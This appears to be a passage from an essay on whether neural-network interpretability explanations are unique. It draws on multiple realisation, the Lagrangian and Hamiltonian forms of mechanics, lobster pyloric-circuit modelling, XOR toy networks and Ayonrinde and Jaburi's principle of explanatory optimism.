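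In *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro challenged the claim that multiple realisation is common. They argue that two systems are a case of multiple realisation only if they do the same thing in relevantly different ways. Shapiro had earlier illustrated this with corkscrews. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one of the same design differ physically but pull out the cork in the same way. A corkscrew with a single lever and one with two wings use different mechanisms, so they are a better example of multiple realisation.

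By this standard, A and B are different realisations of XOR, but tripling A doesn't create a new one. Reordering the units in a layer doesn't either. A functional equivalence class therefore contains far fewer different mechanisms than parameter settings. Polger and Shapiro's standard doesn't settle the dispute about the Clock and the Pizza, though, because we still have to decide which differences are relevant.

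### Several theories for the same evidence

Multiple realisability concerns one algorithm in many networks. The reverse problem, many explanations for one network, is closer to what philosophers of science call underdetermination, where the evidence fits more than one theory. Méloux and colleagues give the example of the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian forms of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions.

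We can see this with a weight of mass m on a spring of stiffness k, where x is the distance from rest. The Lagrangian form uses position and velocity, v:

L = ½mv² − ½kx²

d/dt(∂L/∂v) = ∂L/∂x, which gives m·dv/dt = −kx.

The Hamiltonian form uses position and momentum, p:

H = p²/(2m) + ½kx²

dx/dt = ∂H/∂p = p/m and dp/dt = −∂H/∂x = −kx.

If we substitute p = mv, the second pair of equations becomes the first equation of motion, so no experiment on the spring could distinguish the two forms. Philosophers disagree about whether these are two theories or one theory in two notations. Physicists use whichever is more convenient. Because we can translate each form into the other, the example is closer to relabelling than to rival algorithms. It shows that a science can do well without a unique formulation, but it helps little when two explanations make different predictions about new inputs.

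Interpretability researchers also have much better access to evidence than most scientists. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that these researchers can measure a network exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly and intervene at any point. If two explanations imply different results for some input or intervention, researchers can in principle run that test and reject at least one of them.

Finding the right test may still be impractical. Méloux and colleagues cite results showing that many questions about networks are computationally hard, and suggest that explanations may therefore remain underdetermined. Copies pose a different problem, because the network can contain both.

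### Twenty million versions of a lobster circuit

Neuroscientists have faced this problem in animals. *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (Prinz, Bucher and Marder, 2004) studied the pyloric network, a small circuit that drives rhythmic contractions in the gut of lobsters and other crustaceans. Many researchers assumed that such a circuit needs precise settings to work.

Prinz and colleagues used a model with three cells. One represented a group of electrically connected neurons that fire in bursts, and the other two represented the LP and PY neurons. They simulated more than 20 million versions with different synapse strengths and neuron properties, and very different combinations produced almost indistinguishable rhythms. They concluded that individual animals might differ considerably in these properties and still have circuits that work normally.

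Other simulations have found similar variation in parameters. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* reports that, in a set of model circuits whose neurons all fired in the same order, 7 of the 15 parameters covered more than 94% of their allowed range.

Finding settings that work in a simulation doesn't show which ones animals have. Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues, in *Models wagging the dog*, questioned whether a database of simulated circuits was an adequate way to find out. Grashow, Brookings and Marder (2010) later investigated the question experimentally in *Compensation for Variable Intrinsic Neuronal Excitability by Circuit-Synaptic Interactions*. As their title indicates, interactions between synapses and the rest of a circuit can compensate for differences in how excitable its neurons are. Neural networks call for the same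 caution as simulated circuits, since a region of parameter space may contain many good settings that training never reaches.

If animals differ this much, averaging measurements from several of them can be misleading. Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues showed this in 2002 with a simulated neuron. They collected many parameter settings that made it fire one spike per burst, but when they averaged these settings, the neuron fired three spikes per burst. The working settings lay in a curved region of parameter space, and their average fell outside it.

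Averaging fails in the XOR networks too, even when the only difference is a relabelling. If we swap A's two hidden units, we get a network with the same function. Averaging the two parameter settings gives

h1 = h2 = ReLU(x + y − 0.5), output = −0.5h1 − 0.5h2.

The output is never positive, so this network answers 0 for every input.

In response, some neuroscientists began to build populations of models instead of looking for a single typical one. *Using Multi-Compartment Ensemble Modeling As an Investigative Tool* credits Marder and Taylor with an influential case for this approach. Researchers can then look for what the models in a population have in common. For example, *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* used 100 models of the pyloric network with different parameters and found that changing the synapses disrupted the rhythm less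 than changing the neurons' own properties.

Relationships between parameters can also be more stable than the parameters themselves. Hudson and Prinz found that two ion currents, I_A and I_h, tended to vary together across a population of model neurons. Similarly, the query and key matrices of an attention head can change as long as their product stays the same. But such relationships may hold only under certain conditions. In models of a type of hippocampal neuron, *Using Multi-Compartment Ensemble Modeling* found the relationship between I_A and I_h only when I_h was present in the cell's branches as well as its body.

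Circuits that look the same can also respond differently to a disturbance. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* calls the hidden differences between such circuits "cryptic" variability. For instance, injecting current into a network of oscillating neurons can shift the timing of its rhythm and reveal the strengths of individual connections. The equivalent for an artificial neural network is to test it on inputs or interventions where rival explanations predict different results.

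### One explanation among many

Chen and colleagues think researchers should report a circuit as one valid realisation among many, rather than as *the* mechanism for a task. They also object to common ways of evaluating circuit searches. Some benchmarks compare the result with a circuit that researchers built into the network, and others reward the smallest circuit that works. Both assume that there is one best circuit, so a method could score lower for finding a different valid one.

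This advice is sensible for copies, but with rivals we need to know which explanation is right, and calling them all valid would hide the problem. It is still unclear whether GPT-2's alternative circuits are separate mechanisms. A researcher who reports several circuits should therefore say whether the circuits differ in location or in algorithm, and whether each one controls the behaviour when the rest of the network is running.

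A pragmatist would ask only whether an explanation is useful. Méloux and colleagues connect this view with the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who held that an explanation answers a particular question in a particular context. On this view, two explanations of a network can both be good if they help us predict or control it. Méloux and colleagues interpret part of the debate about dormant pathways this way, since variables that work through these pathways are still useful for control.

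*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) also rejects the idea of one true way to divide a network into parts. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, cells and molecules without treating any one level as the real one. The best level for a network depends on the purpose, such as controlling outputs or detecting deception. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a similar point about precision. A rough explanation may be enough to steer a model, but guaranteeing its safety requires a much more precise one.

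These arguments are convincing for explanations at different levels, but they don't resolve conflicts between explanations with the same purpose and amount of detail, the kind Méloux and colleagues counted. A pragmatist can reply that if two explanations predict different outputs for a new input, at least one will fail the pragmatic test as soon as that input arrives. This is true, but someone who relies on the wrong explanation may find out too late. The pragmatic view is weakest for claims of absence, because controlling a behaviour through one variable doesn't show that the network has no other way to produce it.

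### Stricter tests and common ground

Others would prefer to reduce the number of acceptable explanations. Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the simplest one didn't single out one explanation in their experiments. They also doubt that we should reject a completely different explanation just because it has one more unit. They suggest a more promising approach, which is to require an explanation to account for the whole network, with causal evidence for anything it leaves out.

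In the XOR network with two AND units, this requirement rules out both of the smaller circuits, because each omits a unit that affects the output. This leaves the explanation "h1 computes OR, and h2 and h3 both compute AND". Both smaller circuits were incomplete versions of this explanation, although they had looked incompatible with each other. Stricter tests can therefore be a good way to handle copies, at least when a circuit leaves some of them out.

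Vilas and colleagues recommend combining evidence from several levels. They criticise studies that stop after finding a component with a causal effect. A complete explanation should cover all three of Marr's levels, each of which limits what is plausible at the others.

They give an example from research on speech. Neuroscientists had long known which brain circuits were involved, but understood the role of each part much better once they proposed a sequence of computational steps. Mapping the brain in detail without such theories was less successful, partly because brain circuits rarely correspond one to one with cognitive functions.

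Levels also constrain each other in modular addition, where constant attention rules out the Clock, and the formula for the Pizza predicts particular errors. Williams and colleagues similarly recommend studying edge cases and patterns of errors for signs of particular algorithms. Such evidence is especially useful for ruling out rival explanations, because their predictions may differ on each new kind of test, though more than one explanation may still fit all the evidence.

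Another approach is to look for what all the valid explanations share. Chen and colleagues doubt that circuits have a common core, but their indirect object circuits shared edges, and so did circuits for other tasks. In each of nine benchmarks, 20 circuits had between 9 and 37 edges in common, even though the search penalised overlap. When the researchers removed the three edges of the smallest core from their indirect object circuits, average accuracy fell to 52.3%, close to guessing.

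But a list of shared parts isn't necessarily an explanation. The two small circuits in our XOR network share only h1, which computes OR, so their common part can't solve the task. They do share an algorithm, though each computes AND in a different place. Comparing the roles of components is therefore better than counting shared edges. However, as we accept more explanations as valid, the description they share can only become less specific, until it specifies only the function the network computes.

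### Does interpretability depend on uniqueness?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that mechanistic interpretability depends on a different assumption, which they call the principle of explanatory optimism. Its strong form is that humans can understand everything important about how certain intelligent systems behave, and its weak form is that they can understand most of the important behaviour. Both forms apply to systems that contain "explanatory knowledge" and do not exceed some level of complexity, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave for others to define.

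The alternative is that networks rely on alien concepts, which humans couldn't understand even with good explanations and unlimited time. If most of a network's important concepts were alien, researchers would have little hope of explaining it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi present the principle as a conjecture and ask other researchers to make it precise and try to prove it.

Explanatory optimism is the view that an understandable explanation exists, and there could be several. An explanation could also be unique but impossible to understand. For example, we can always write down every calculation that a network performs on a given input. There is only one such record, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that it even proves what the output will be. But for a large network, it is far too long to be illuminating.

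This record also shows why an explanation can be wrong even when many are possible. Every explanation of the network's response to that input has to be consistent with the same calculations. Many explanations are possible because summaries of those calculations can leave out different details.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two kinds of universality. The first is that sufficiently large networks all learn the same concepts. The second is that humans can learn whatever concepts a network uses, even if they don't already have them. Explanatory optimism requires only the second. If the Clock and the Pizza are two algorithms, they count against only the first, since people can understand both algorithms.

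Ayonrinde and Jaburi's separate claim that each network has a unique ur-explanation rests on the no-miracles argument, which Putnam used to defend scientific realism. If scientific theories were far from the truth, their successful predictions would be a miracle, so the best theories are probably close to the truth. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply this reasoning twice:

1. Networks make accurate predictions about new data, so their internal representations probably correspond to something real.
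2. If an explanation accurately predicts a network's activations at every layer, and these activations pass causal tests of what they represent, it is probably close to the ur-explanation.

The first step is open to an objection from Oh and Jin, who argue that a model can predict a phenomenon reliably without sharing its structure. The model might use correlations unrelated to the phenomenon's causes. The second step is more plausible, because researchers can compare an explanation directly with the network.

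But neither step establishes uniqueness. Success is evidence that an explanation is roughly right, but several explanations can be equally successful, as the two forms of mechanics are. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that even if there is a unique ur-explanation, the best explanation for a person depends on that person's concepts and goals. Researchers could therefore need several explanations of the same network.

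Non-uniqueness may even make explanatory optimism more plausible, since each additional explanation is another chance to find one that people can understand. But researchers may choose a readable explanation over a more accurate one that is harder to follow.
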